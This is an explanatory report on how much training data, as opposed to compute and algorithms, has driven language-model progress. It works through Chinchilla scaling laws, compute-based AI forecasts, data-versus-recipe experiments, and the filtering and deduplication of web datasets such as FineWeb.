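# Training data as a driver of AI capability separate from compute

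## What do compute-based forecasts assume about training data?

Training data is the material an AI model learns from. For a language model, it is mostly text and computer code, and increasingly tasks that the model attempts during training. Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic computers do to train the model. Most quantitative forecasts of AI progress are based on compute. The forecaster estimates how much compute an ability would require, then estimates when a developer could afford that much, which gives the forecast date. Forecasters treat data either as something that grows along with compute or as part of a general allowance for better software.

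Critics of these forecasts object that training data affects a model's capability independently of compute. Two developers with the same chips can end up with models of different capability because one has better text, and a developer who runs short of good text may find that adding chips helps less than it used to. The strength of this objection depends on what the forecasters assume about data, and most of those assumptions are in a few short formulas.

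### Parameters, tokens and arithmetic

A language model is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. It processes text as tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. In pre-training, the first and broadest stage, the model repeatedly predicts the next token across a huge body of text, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the parameters slightly after each batch to improve the model's predictions. Post-training then shapes the model through worked examples, human feedback or reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives a reward for success.

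Researchers count training compute in FLOP, floating-point operations, each of them a single addition or multiplication. For pre-training, a rule of thumb ties compute to the other two quantities:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

Here $C$ is training compute in FLOP, $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition to process a token, and working out how to adjust that parameter takes about four more operations. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training took roughly $3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP.

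The rule leaves the developer a choice, because the same compute budget can train a large model on little data or a small model on a lot. Experiments are needed to determine which predicts text better, and their results let forecasters treat the amount of data as a by-product of compute.

### The Chinchilla rule

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models to find the best split. The models ranged from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters and read between 5 and 500 billion tokens. One of the team's methods was to fit a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's error from its size and its data:

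$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$L$ is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. $E$ is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the penalty for having only $N$ parameters, and the third is the penalty for having seen only $D$ tokens. The constants $E$, $A$, $B$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ come from fitting the curve to the training runs. With exponents of about 0.35, a value that *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) uses, doubling the tokens shrinks the data penalty by about 22 percent, and doubling the parameters shrinks the parameter penalty by the same proportion.

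To spend a budget well, the developer makes $L$ as small as possible while keeping $6ND$ equal to $C$. Putting $D = C/(6N)$ into the law, differentiating with respect to $N$ and setting the result to zero gives

$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}} = \frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}}$$

At the best split, in other words, one percent more parameters would reduce the loss by as much as one percent more tokens would. Solving for each quantity gives

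$$N_{opt} \propto C^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}, \qquad D_{opt} \propto C^{\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)}$$

If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are equal, both powers are one half. Quadrupling the compute then doubles both the parameters and the tokens, so the ratio of tokens to parameters is the same at every compute budget.

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the power for data in three ways. They got 0.50 by reading the lowest loss off their training curves, 0.51 by fixing nine compute budgets and varying the model size within each, and 0.54 from the fitted law. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had earlier (2020) estimated it at 0.27, which implies that developers with ten times the compute should train a model 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Under the equal split, both grow about 3.2 times. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to Kaplan's team having used one training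 length and one learning-rate schedule for all its models, which made short runs look worse than they needed to be.

They then tested the prediction at full scale. Gopher, an earlier model from the same company, DeepMind, had 280 billion parameters and had read 300 billion tokens. For the same compute they trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent against Gopher's 60.0. Chinchilla's ratio, 20 tokens per parameter, became the rule of thumb, and its name stuck to the rule. The team also projected what larger budgets would call for:

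| Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 20 billion |
| 10 billion | 1.2 × 10²² | 205 billion |
| 67 billion | 5.8 × 10²³ | 1.5 trillion |
| 1 trillion | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 21 trillion |
| 10 trillion | 1.3 × 10²⁸ | 216 trillion |

If the ratio of tokens to parameters is a constant $r$, the token count is $\sqrt{rC/6}$, so a forecaster can calculate the amount of data from the training compute $C$. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research group Epoch AI updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models grows by a factor of five each year. If developers used all of that compute for pre-training at a constant ratio, they would need about 2.2 times as many tokens every year, or about 56 times as many after five years, and the formula does not account for where those tokens would come from.

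Developers often depart from the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, mostly by using more data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that they train small models far past this ratio because small models are cheap to run. Going from 20 to 80 tokens per parameter doubles the tokens needed for a given amount of compute.

The law also has conditions that are easy to forget when it is used as a rule of thumb. Every run used to fit it made less than one full pass through its dataset, so no model trained on repeated data. Hoffmann and colleagues call this the infinite data regime, which fairly describes a world in which text is not scarce. $D$ is also only a count of tokens, regardless of their quality. It is the same for a trillion tokens of textbooks as for a trillion tokens of spam, so any difference between them has to show up in the fitted constants.

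Hoffmann and colleagues repeated part of their analysis on cleaned web text and on computer code, and again found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion, so that result is fairly robust. The ratio of tokens to parameters looks less robust. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the original fit, cites work in which higher-quality data called for fewer tokens per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues also speculated that larger datasets would help only if the data was of high quality.

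### Effective compute

The scaling law describes one way of building models at one time. Methods improve, so to account for both better software and more compute, forecasters usually convert software improvements into an equivalent increase in compute. A new method's compute multiplier is how many times more compute the old method would need to match its result. Effective compute is actual training compute times that multiplier, relative to some reference year.

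Suppose that the methods of 2024 need $6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to reach a certain test score, and the methods of 2026 reach it with $2 \times 10^{24}$. The multiplier is 3. A developer who spends $5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP in 2026 then has $1.5 \times 10^{25}$ effective FLOP in 2024 terms. (This works neatly only if the multiplier is the same for small and large runs, which is a strong assumption.)

The example does not specify what improved between 2024 and 2026, and the definition doesn't require it to. The multiplier would be 3 whether the improvement came from a better network design or a cleaner dataset. An essay in Epoch AI's newsletter defines software progress as a fall in the compute needed for a given ability "through better algorithms or data", and gives the filtering of training data as one example. Most people call the same quantity algorithmic progress, a name the essay describes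 as probably a bit of a misnomer.

Statistical estimates also fail to separate better data from better algorithms. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) splits effective compute into effective parameters and effective data. Because $C$ is proportional to $N$ times $D$, it adds their growth rates to get a total, which is a doubling about every 8.4 months. Effective data is the token count adjusted for progress over time. If models get more out of each token from one year to the next, the adjustment rises, whether the learning procedure improved or the tokens did.

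### Data in four forecasts

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, worked out how much compute it would take to train transformative AI, meaning a model whose effect on the world would be at least as profound as the Industrial Revolution. The estimate predates Chinchilla and has its own way of getting from model size to data. In the group of hypotheses to which Cotra gives the most weight, the model does about as much processing as a human brain, and

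$$\text{training FLOP} = F \times H \times KP^{\alpha}$$

$F$ is the arithmetic the model performs per subjective second, the time in which it takes in as much as a person does in one second. $P$ is its number of parameters. $KP^{\alpha}$ is the number of data points it needs, where $K$ and $\alpha$ are constants (this $\alpha$ is unrelated to the Chinchilla one). $H$, the effective horizon, is the length of one data point in subjective seconds. It is roughly how long the model must run before anyone can tell whether a small change has made it better or worse, which may be a single token for producing grammatical English but could be months for learning to do original research.

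Cotra uses the formula to estimate the compute needed to train a model that picks up an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person does. She assumes a horizon of one hour, or 3,600 subjective seconds, and a model between a bee and a mouse in size, with 3 billion parameters and $10^{11}$ FLOP per subjective second. With $K = 1700$ and $\alpha = 0.8$, the model needs about 65 billion data points, and the total is about $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. (The printed calculation has $10^{11}$ in place of the parameter count, but the stated total is correct for 3 billion parameters.) At her price for compute, the run would cost 200 million dollars.

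Sixty-five billion data points of an hour each amount to more than seven million years of play. The $200 million covers only the computation, so someone would still have to supply games varied enough to fill those years. Cotra gives the example "assuming that training data is not a bottleneck", and it depends heavily on this assumption.

Her forecast accounts for data through the horizon length, an assumption about what counts as one training example, which she names as her biggest source of uncertainty. According to Epoch AI's summary of the report, horizons of up to 1,000 seconds centre the estimate near $10^{32}$ FLOP, while horizons between about twelve days and thirty-two years centre it near $10^{37}$, 100,000 times higher. She models the demand for data but not the supply. A summary on the blog Cold Takes lists the difficulty of getting training data and environments for crucial tasks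 among the things "essentially not modeled". An environment here is a setting, usually simulated, in which a model practises tasks. She built the forecast on compute partly because, as Epoch AI's summary points out, compute has a standard unit, and "data" and "algorithms" do not.

Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, took over Cotra's distribution for training requirements and asked a further question: once AI can readily automate a fifth of cognitive tasks, how long until it can automate all of them? Davidson's best guess is that the gap amounts to a factor of 10,000 in effective compute, and his model calculates how fast the world crosses it from the identity

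$$\text{effective compute} = \text{software} \times \text{FLOP per dollar} \times \text{dollars spent}$$

for the largest training run. Growth in effective compute is the sum of the growth rates of those three factors. His median simulation crosses the gap in about three years. None of the three factors is data, and he says so himself: his list of limitations notes that the framework covers software and compute "but not data/environments". Since the requirement comes from Cotra, her assumptions about the demand for data are still in there, inside the threshold. A shortage has no way of slowing the approach to it unless the user turns down the software term by hand.

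*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's economic model of automation, takes the idea furthest. It treats effective compute as a sufficient statistic for AI capability, which means that once you know the effective compute, no other fact about the inputs would improve your estimate. (The $D$ in the model's training equation stands for the effective compute used in training at each moment, not for data.) *GATE* acknowledges that this leaves out data availability, and defends the choice by arguing that few factors predict capability as well as software-adjusted compute. This defence is weaker than it looks, because the software adjustment also captures improvements in data.

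Epoch AI warns, under the heading "Failure to incorporate data production", that the simplification could make its model's timelines too optimistic if compute is plentiful but data becomes the bottleneck. It is most concerned about tasks that need a physical body or physical experiments, where data is expensive to gather. It lists explicit modelling of data requirements and availability as future work.

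*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (December 2025), by the forecasters behind the *AI 2027* scenario, estimates the effective compute needed to automate coding by extrapolating the length of coding tasks that models can complete. This method does not use a brain-sized network or a horizon length, so it gives no explicit figure for how much data is needed. Eli Lifland, one of the team, writes that the model implicitly assumes any data progress to be proportional to algorithmic progress, which means that data keeps improving as long as algorithms do. Lifland thinks data could be more or less of a constraint than this, and partly for this reason he lengthened his median forecast from late 2030 to mid 2032. He does not say how much of the change is due to data and how much is due to unknown mistakes in the model.

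Leaving out data has not so far caused these forecasts to overestimate the pace of progress. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective on Cotra's report, cites a comparison that found both Cotra and Davidson underestimated the yearly growth of effective compute. This is evidence against the idea that data was already holding progress back in the early 2020s. It is poor evidence that data doesn't matter, because better data would have shown up as growth in effective compute.

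### Three claims inside one objection

People who criticize these forecasts for neglecting data may be making any of three claims. Each can be true without the others, and each requires different evidence.

One claim is that forecasts already include gains from better data, counted as algorithmic progress. The definition of effective compute allows this, and there is at least one clear case. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72 percent of the efficiency gains it measured, on a logarithmic scale and at 2023 compute levels, to the switch from an older network design, the LSTM, to the transformer. It attributes most of the rest to the move from Kaplan's balance of model size and data to Chinchilla's. A decision to use more text per parameter was therefore counted as a better algorithm. Whether improvements in text quality account for much of the measured progress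 is a separate empirical question. If they do, the forecasts already include data, and anyone who adds a data term to the measured trend counts the same gain twice. The problem would then be the extrapolation, which assumes that data will keep improving at its past rate.

Another claim is that data can change what a model can do while compute stays fixed. Comparing Chinchilla with Gopher settles this for quantity, since Chinchilla used the same training compute but more than four times the tokens, and was the better model. The comparison is little help in judging the effect of data quality, because both models drew on the same collection of text in slightly different proportions. A test of quality would keep the model size and token count the same and change only the text. Even if the claim held in such tests, data could explain little of the past progress in AI if developers made most of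 their gains elsewhere. The claim could also hold for small models but fade for large ones.

The remaining claim, that a shortage of data would weaken the link between compute and progress, does not depend on differences in data quality. In the Chinchilla formula, if $D$ stops growing, the loss cannot fall below $E + B/D^{\beta}$ however many parameters the developer adds. The claim matters in practice only if useful data runs short at the scale of coming training runs and developers lack a substitute. If they can use compute to make data that trains a model as well as new human text does, the data supply can keep growing with compute, though none of the four forecasts includes the compute needed to make that data.

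## How much of past progress came from better data?

Researchers measure software progress indirectly. They compare models from different years, estimate how much of the improvement came from bigger models and more tokens, and attribute the rest to better algorithms. Some of that remainder comes from better text, but its share is hard to estimate from past models because developers nearly always changed several things at once.

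### Progress as a remainder

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu took this approach in 2022 with models that classify images. They fitted a formula patterned on scaling laws, then divided the credit using Shapley values, a method from game theory for splitting a joint result among its contributors. The Shapley value of compute, for example, is the average improvement from adding compute, taken over every possible order of adding the factors. According to the summary in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, better algorithms accounted for 25 to 70 percent of the gains, compute for 30 to 55 percent and larger datasets for 10 to 30 percent. The share for data covers only its quantity, so a better-chosen set of images of the same size would have counted as a better algorithm.

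*Algorithmic progress in language models* applies the method to over 200 language models from 2012 to 2023, all tested on the same few collections of Wikipedia articles and older, mostly newspaper, text. It starts from the Chinchilla formula and replaces the parameter count $N$ and the token count $D$ with effective versions that grow over time:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = N e^{\alpha'(Y-Y_0)}, \qquad D_{\text{eff}} = D e^{\beta'(Y-Y_0)}$$

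$Y$ is the year a model came out, $Y_0$ is a reference year, and $\alpha'$ and $\beta'$ are the rates of progress, estimated by fitting the formula to the models. The year stands in for everything developers changed over time, which, according to the paper, includes the quality of their data.

Extending the resulting trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a 22,000-fold gain. Physical compute grew about a millionfold over the same years.

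The paper attributes 16.8 percent of the improvement between a recurrent network of 2012 and GPT-3 to getting more out of each token, which could reflect better data, and only 2.1 percent to getting more out of each parameter. Anson Ho, a joint first author, has since called this pretty weak evidence in an essay for Epoch AI, because the uncertainty is very wide and small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes reversed the split. Even a reliable split would not settle how much of the improvement came from better data, since a better optimiser also gets more out of each token.

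The measured effect of better data also depends on the test. A dataset full of worked mathematics problems may make a model much better at mathematics but hardly better at predicting Wikipedia. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, suspects that better data has mostly improved performance on benchmarks and in applications rather than loss. If so, the factor of 22,000, which is based entirely on loss, reflects less of the progress from data than a trend in benchmark scores would.

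### Millidge's case for data

Beren Millidge, technology chief of the open-source model developer Zyphra, argued in August 2025 that most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is data progress, and that forecasters should model compute, algorithms and data separately. Millidge drew on experience in the field and did not offer detailed measurements.

Millidge mainly compares Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, with Qwen3, which Alibaba released in 2025. He writes that their network designs and training setups are nearly the same, yet Qwen3 is far more capable. Llama 2 learned mostly from lightly filtered web pages, while Qwen3 learned from a larger collection with a great deal of synthetic mathematics, code and question-answering, written to build the abilities that benchmarks measure. Millidge also points to models that improved at a fixed size and compute budget, such as the Phi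 series, which Microsoft trained on textbook-style text.

The comparison suggests that better data helped, but it does not isolate the effect of quality. Qwen3's dataset was also bigger, and training a model of the same size on more tokens uses more compute, so some of the difference comes from compute, which forecasters already track. Millidge would reply that no amount of Llama 2's data would have closed the gap at a reasonable cost. That is plausible, but nobody has trained a model to test it. He also argues that a model of GPT-4's size trained on GPT-3's data would probably have been much worse, and that outsiders credit the improvement to scale because no developer released such a model.

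He also cites how much developers spend on data. Scale AI and Surge AI, which sell labelled data, each had revenue of around a billion dollars, mostly from AI developers as far as he could tell. Spending on this scale shows that developers expect data to improve their models, but not how much compute the data saves them. Much of the money also goes to expert answers and practice tasks used in post-training, which the trend in pre-training efficiency does not cover.

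Millidge uses "quality" to mean how closely the data matches the tasks that people want models to do, which in practice often means the benchmarks. He compares the result to the Flynn effect, the long rise in human IQ scores over the twentieth century. On this reading, part of the measured progress comes from preparing models for the tests. In the discussion *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Millidge described a future in which models excel at whatever people put into a benchmark but fail to generalise beyond it. He thought this unlikely because models already show some generalisation from reinforcement learning.

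The most useful part of his argument is a proposed experiment that would hold compute fixed and train a model with each combination of an old or new training recipe and an old or new dataset. He said he would bet heavily that the datasets would account for more of the improvement than the recipes.

### Crossing recipes with datasets

Patel and Han published such an experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, which appeared on the website of Dwarkesh Patel's podcast on 8 September 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public recipe and one public dataset. A recipe here means everything about training except the text and the budget, including the network design, the optimiser, the initial parameter values and the learning rate schedule.

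The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The datasets run from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb. OpenWebText is modeled on GPT-2's training data and contains about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, with duplicates removed. UltraFineWeb draws on scrapes of the whole web, filtered by a classifier trained to pick out the text most likely to improve a model.

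Patel and Han trained models on combinations of the seven recipes and seven datasets, with budgets from $10^{17}$ to $10^{19}$ FLOP. They compared the models on OLMES, a suite of ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice benchmarks. They could not use loss because some datasets are more predictable than others, and a model has an advantage on text that resembles its training data. Benchmark scores are noisier than loss, so they repeated some runs with different random seeds.

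At $10^{19}$ FLOP, they found a gain of 12.0 times from the newer data and 3.7 times from the newer recipes. In other words, the data of 2019 takes about twelve times as much compute as the data of 2025 to reach the same score. They also estimated yearly rates, including one for changing both together:

| Change, 2019 to 2025 | Gain per year | Gain over six years |
|---|---|---|
| Newer data | 1.51× | 12.0× |
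| Newer recipe | 1.24× | 3.7× |
| Both, if the gains multiplied | about 1.9× | 44× |
| Both, as measured | 1.57× | about 15× |

The result supports Millidge's bet, at least for small models. It also seems to reflect the quality of the text more than the quantity. At 20 tokens per parameter, $10^{19}$ FLOP is enough to train a model of about 290 million parameters on about 6 billion tokens, and even OpenWebText has that many. If Patel and Han stayed close to that ratio, none of their models had to repeat text. Training GPT-3 on its 300 billion tokens would have taken more than 30 passes through OpenWebText, so at larger scales the size of the newer collections would matter too.

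### Are the two gains independent?

Patel and Han describe the gains from data and recipes as mostly independent, meaning that a better recipe helps about as much on old text as on new text. Their evidence is 49 models, one for each pairing of a recipe and a dataset, each trained once at $3.16 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP. A formula that adds a number for the recipe to a number for the dataset explains 88 percent of the variance in the scores.

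This is a weaker test than it sounds. Take a grid with just four models:

| | Old recipe | New recipe |
|---|---|---|
| **Old data** | 30 | 32 |
| **New data** | 34 | 34 |

Here the new recipe adds two points on the old data and none on the new data, so the gains are not independent. The best additive formula, which predicts 30.5, 31.5, 33.5 and 34.5, is off by half a point in every cell but still explains 91 percent of the variance. A grid of 49 models is harder to fit than a grid of four, and some of the unexplained 12 percent is surely noise. But with one run per pairing, there is no way to tell noise from interaction, so the gains could overlap a good deal even though an additive formula explains 88 percent of the variance.

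The two gains appear to overlap when measured in compute. If they were independent, the multipliers of 12.0 and 3.7 would combine to give 44, but the measured joint gain of 1.57 times a year compounds to only about 15.

Scores can add up perfectly while multipliers fall short like this, because a multiplier depends on how quickly scores rise with compute. Suppose that a model with the old data and the old recipe scores 30, and gains 4 points for every tenfold increase in compute. The new recipe adds 2 points, the new data adds 4, and the two together add 6. If scores rise by $k$ points per tenfold increase in compute, a gain of $\Delta$ points is worth a multiplier of

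$$M = 10^{\Delta/k}$$

With $k = 4$, the recipe has the same effect as using $10^{2/4}$, or 3.2, times as much compute, and the data has the same effect as using $10^{4/4}$, or 10, times as much. Together they are equivalent to $10^{6/4}$, or 32, times as much compute, the product of the two. Adding scores is the same as multiplying compute as long as all the curves are straight and equally steep.

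Models with both improvements might instead gain 5 points per tenfold increase in compute, rather than 4, while still scoring 36 at the original budget. The grid of scores would be the same. The new model's budget could then be cut by a factor of $10^{6/5}$, or about 16, before its score fell to 30, but the old model would still need about 32 times as much compute to reach 36. Both factors are reasonable definitions of the multiplier, and they differ by a factor of two for the same six-point gain.

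Curves that bend cause a similar problem, and scores on multiple-choice tests do bend, because weak models score near chance and strong ones approach the maximum. The additive pattern also comes from one budget, $3.16 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP, while the multipliers of 12.0 and 3.7 apply at about three times that. If the curves have different slopes, scores that add up at one budget won't add up at the other.

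Real overlap is also possible, since an optimiser that copes well with messy text is worth less once the text has been cleaned. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT, reports a gap of about the same size among changes to the recipe alone. The separate gains from a list of improvements, including the switch to the transformer, multiplied to 21.7 times, but a model with all of them was only 7.9 times as efficient as one with none. For four of the later changes, the corresponding figures were 3.55 and 1.33. The team suggests that an old part often works worse in a modern model than it did among the parts it was designed for. If so, removing one part at a time exaggerates what each is worth.

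Data contributed more than the recipe at this scale, though the overlap between their gains makes data's exact share less certain. Upgrading the data first brings a 12-fold gain, which the recipe then multiplies by only about 1.25. Upgrading the recipe first brings a 3.7-fold gain, which the data then multiplies by about 4. Averaging the two orders on a logarithmic scale, as a Shapley calculation would, gives roughly 7-fold for data and 2.1-fold for the recipe, so data gets about 70 percent of the joint gain. Ignoring the overlap gives data about two thirds.

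More surprisingly, newer data and newer recipes together brought a gain of only 15 times. *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimates that the compute needed for a given result halves every 8.4 months, which would bring a gain of about 380 times over six years. The comparison is rough because the periods and tests differ, but those differences alone are unlikely to explain a 25-fold gap. Better data could therefore explain most of the gain in the experiment but little of the trend that forecasters extrapolate.

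### Gains that grow with scale

The MIT team found the same shortfall by working in the opposite direction. For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, first released in November 2025 and since revised, they took a transformer with 3.6 million parameters and undid modern improvements one at a time. Most of the improvements were worth less than a factor of two. The team then added estimates from other papers for improvements they hadn't tested, including up to 3 times for better datasets. The total was still only about 76 times, compared with the 22,000 times implied by the historical trend.

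They then trained transformers and LSTMs, the older design, at a range of sizes, and found that the transformer's advantage grows with the budget. The loss of each design, minus the part that no model can remove, falls as a power of compute:

$$L - E = a\,C^{-\alpha}$$

The exponent $\alpha$ came out at 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for modern transformers. To find the transformer's compute multiplier $f(C)$, you set the loss of an LSTM with budget $C$ equal to the loss of a transformer with budget $C/f$. Solving for $f$ gives

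$$f(C) \propto C^{\,1 - 0.067/0.093} \approx C^{0.28}$$

so every tenfold increase in compute nearly doubles the advantage. Extended to the budgets of 2023, the switch from LSTMs to early transformers is worth 352 times. The move from Kaplan's balance of parameters and tokens to Chinchilla's, which also matters more in larger runs, adds a factor of 3.7. Everything else in the main total is worth 2.6. The product is about 3,360, and the two changes that grow with scale make up 88 percent of it on a logarithmic scale.

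This is a problem for a trend that uses the calendar year as a proxy for progress. Byrnes imagines that the field switched to transformers in 2018 and then changed only the size of its training runs. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM would keep growing, and the statistical method would record new algorithmic progress every year, although nobody had invented anything. The MIT team points out that the measured progress also depends on the baseline. For one imagined series of ever larger modern models, efficiency grows by about 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs but not at all relative to ordinary transformers.

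The exact total is very uncertain. If the gap between the two exponents is a quarter smaller or larger than measured, and the curves still pass through the same point at $10^{16}$ FLOP, the total ranges from 485 to 35,860. The finding that the two changes account for most of the progress is more robust, and it held in every version the team tried.

The 88 percent is of limited use for judging data, though, because the team trained every model on C4, a cleaned collection of web text, and so could not detect any gain from better data. The team considered published estimates of that gain too uncertain to include in the main total. Those estimates come mostly from a comparison in which older web datasets were within a factor of 3 of one another at budgets of $10^{20}$ to $10^{22}$ FLOP. However, the researchers who made that comparison reported a gain of 10 times for their own new dataset. The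 revised paper acknowledges that newer collections such as UltraFineWeb may have a larger effect, citing Patel and Han.

Adding data back in changes the shares less than one might think. With a factor of 3 for data, the total rises to about 10,000, and data makes up 12 percent of it on a logarithmic scale. With Patel and Han's factor of 12, it makes up 23 percent. (This assumes that the data gain holds at large budgets and multiplies with the others, and both assumptions probably flatter data.)

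The two experiments conflict less than their headline results suggest. Patel and Han start in 2019 with GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so they leave out the switch from LSTMs to transformers, the largest single change in the MIT accounts. In both experiments, changes to the recipe after that switch brought modest gains in small models. Data looks like the main source of progress if you start in 2019 and keep the models small, but a minor one if you start with LSTMs and extrapolate to large compute budgets.

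### Ho's weighing of the two explanations

Anson Ho compared the two explanations in the essay for Epoch AI, which came out before Patel and Han's experiment. His best guess is that software progress, including post-training, cuts the compute needed for a given ability by about 10 times a year, with a range of 2 to 50. He finds this hard to reconcile with how models have changed. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with openly available parameters, came out almost six years after GPT-2. At that rate, it should be about a million times as efficient, but its network design isn't different enough to explain that.

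Among explanations based on data, Ho finds synthetic data and distillation the most convincing. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of another, usually larger model. DistilBERT, an early example from 2019, kept 97 percent of the abilities of the model it learned from, with 40 percent fewer parameters and about 3 percent of the training compute. A few gains of 30 times or more would account for much of a millionfold improvement. But Ho points out that the usual count of training compute leaves out the larger model that produced the data. Some of this progress therefore comes from uncounted compute. In addition, several of the estimates he collected were meant to exclude distilled models and synthetic data, and they still show rapid progress.

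Ho takes the MIT results seriously as evidence for scale but lists reasons for caution. The team's largest LSTM runs used less than $10^{17}$ FLOP and its transformer runs stayed below about $10^{18}$, so applying the curves at $10^{23}$ means extrapolating across at least five orders of magnitude. The version he read implied progress of 2.23 times a year at that scale, well short of his figure of 10. Scale also doesn't explain why models had improved a lot over the previous year with little growth in training compute, since an improvement whose benefit grows with compute can't do much while compute is flat. Ho thinks better data, which can help without more compute, explains that year better.

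He concludes that both matter, and that the numbers don't clearly fit either explanation. Both explanations can be true, since better data might itself make the scaling curve steeper.

Patel and Han's experiment supplies one of the measurements Ho asked for, but a joint gain of 1.57 times a year is too small to account for even the bottom of his range. Perhaps most software progress comes from things neither experiment tested, such as post-training and synthetic data, or appears only in large runs. Or the estimates may be too high. Ho cites a critique by the economist Parker Whitfill, who argues that some developers have better software than others at any given time, and that ignoring this could make measured growth as much as nine times too fast.

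The cost of matching GPT-2 is a single well-documented case that gives a rough cross-check. OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2 in 2019. By early 2026, the researcher Andrej Karpathy could match its score on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, using a small open project called nanochat. Byrnes splits this 600-fold drop in cost into factors of 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for better learning algorithms, 2.5 for running the hardware more efficiently and 8 for better data. These are guesses, and he chose them to multiply to 600. Still, he credits data with more of the drop than algorithms, though by a smaller margin than Patel and Han do.

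### Limits of the experiment

Patel and Han's largest training budget was about 30,000 times smaller than GPT-3's, and they acknowledge that filtering may help less in larger training runs. A small model can learn only a limited amount, so its developer has to choose the training data carefully, while a large model may be able to learn from poor text without much harm. Experiments at several scales could test whether the gains from filtering shrink as training runs grow.

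Small runs also understate the value of recipes. Patel and Han argue that much research on network design made large runs possible, by keeping training stable or fitting a long text into memory. FlashAttention, a faster way of doing one of the transformer's central calculations, saves time and memory but hardly changes the number of operations, so a comparison at equal FLOP doesn't capture those savings. Similarly, a test on small models doesn't show the benefit of a method that prevents failures found only in large ones.

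The tests were easy and mostly multiple-choice. The makers of recent datasets choose their filters partly by checking which text raises scores on such tests, so some of the factor of 12 may come from text that matches the tests more closely. The same data could bring a much smaller gain on tests of programming or of work with long documents, or a larger one if the newer collection happens to contain more of the right material. Short questions also can't measure the benefit of recipes that let a model handle long texts.

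Patel and Han's experiment used no post-training and did not examine synthetic data, both of which are central to Millidge's argument. It therefore did not measure the effect of the billions of dollars that developers spend on expert answers, practice tasks and generated text. Patel and Han also note that many of the gains of the last two years came from outside pre-training. Their factor of 12 is an estimate for public web text, so the total effect of better data on commercial models could be considerably larger.

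The comparison also ends with the recipes and datasets of 2025, and progress in pre-training has sped up since. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analyse loss figures that OpenAI published for 13 of its models, all tested on the same sample of the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times as fast. A plot of loss against release date cannot show whether more compute, a better recipe or better data caused the acceleration. Because the test consists of code, training on more code could account for part of it.

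## Does filtering the data still help as training runs grow?

Patel and Han found their 12-fold gain from newer data in training runs of at most $10^{19}$ FLOP. Most of the datasets they compared are different selections from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages that has been growing since 2007. The gain therefore came largely from filtering, or choosing which part of a larger collection to train on. Discarding 98 percent of the archive doesn't hurt a small run, which would have used only a tiny part of the archive anyway, but a large run may need the discarded text.

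### From web pages to a training set

Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues built the FineWeb training set from 96 snapshots of Common Crawl (*The FineWeb Datasets*, 2024). They tested their choices by training models of 1.71 billion parameters that differed only in their training text.

The team first separated the writing on each web page from the code, menus, cookie notices and advertisements around it. Common Crawl offers a plain-text version, but it keeps many of the menus, and models trained on it did worse than models trained on text the team extracted itself. The team then dropped adult sites, kept only pages that a classifier recognised as English, and used rules to filter out repetitive text, which left about 36 trillion tokens.

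The next step was to remove duplicates, since websites copy one another constantly. Comparing every pair of pages would take far too long, so the team used a shortcut called MinHash. It breaks each page into overlapping runs of five words and computes 112 numbers from them, in such a way that two pages with a fraction $s$ of their runs in common agree on any one number with probability $s$. The numbers form 14 groups of eight, and two pages count as duplicates if they agree on a whole group. The chance of that is

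$$1-(1-s^{8})^{14}$$

The procedure catches about 77 percent of pairs that share three quarters of their runs, but only 5 percent of pairs that share half.

Removing duplicates across the whole archive left 4 trillion tokens, and models trained on them were hardly better than models trained with the duplicates left in. The team had started from the newest snapshot and worked backwards, which deleted up to 90 percent of the text in the oldest snapshots. They then trained one model on the text that remained from a 2013 snapshot and another on the text they had deleted from it, and the model trained on the deleted text did better. The remaining text contained more advertisements and lists of keywords, perhaps because good pages tend to stay online and so appear in later snapshots too. Removing duplicates within each snapshot separately left 20 trillion tokens and worked much better.

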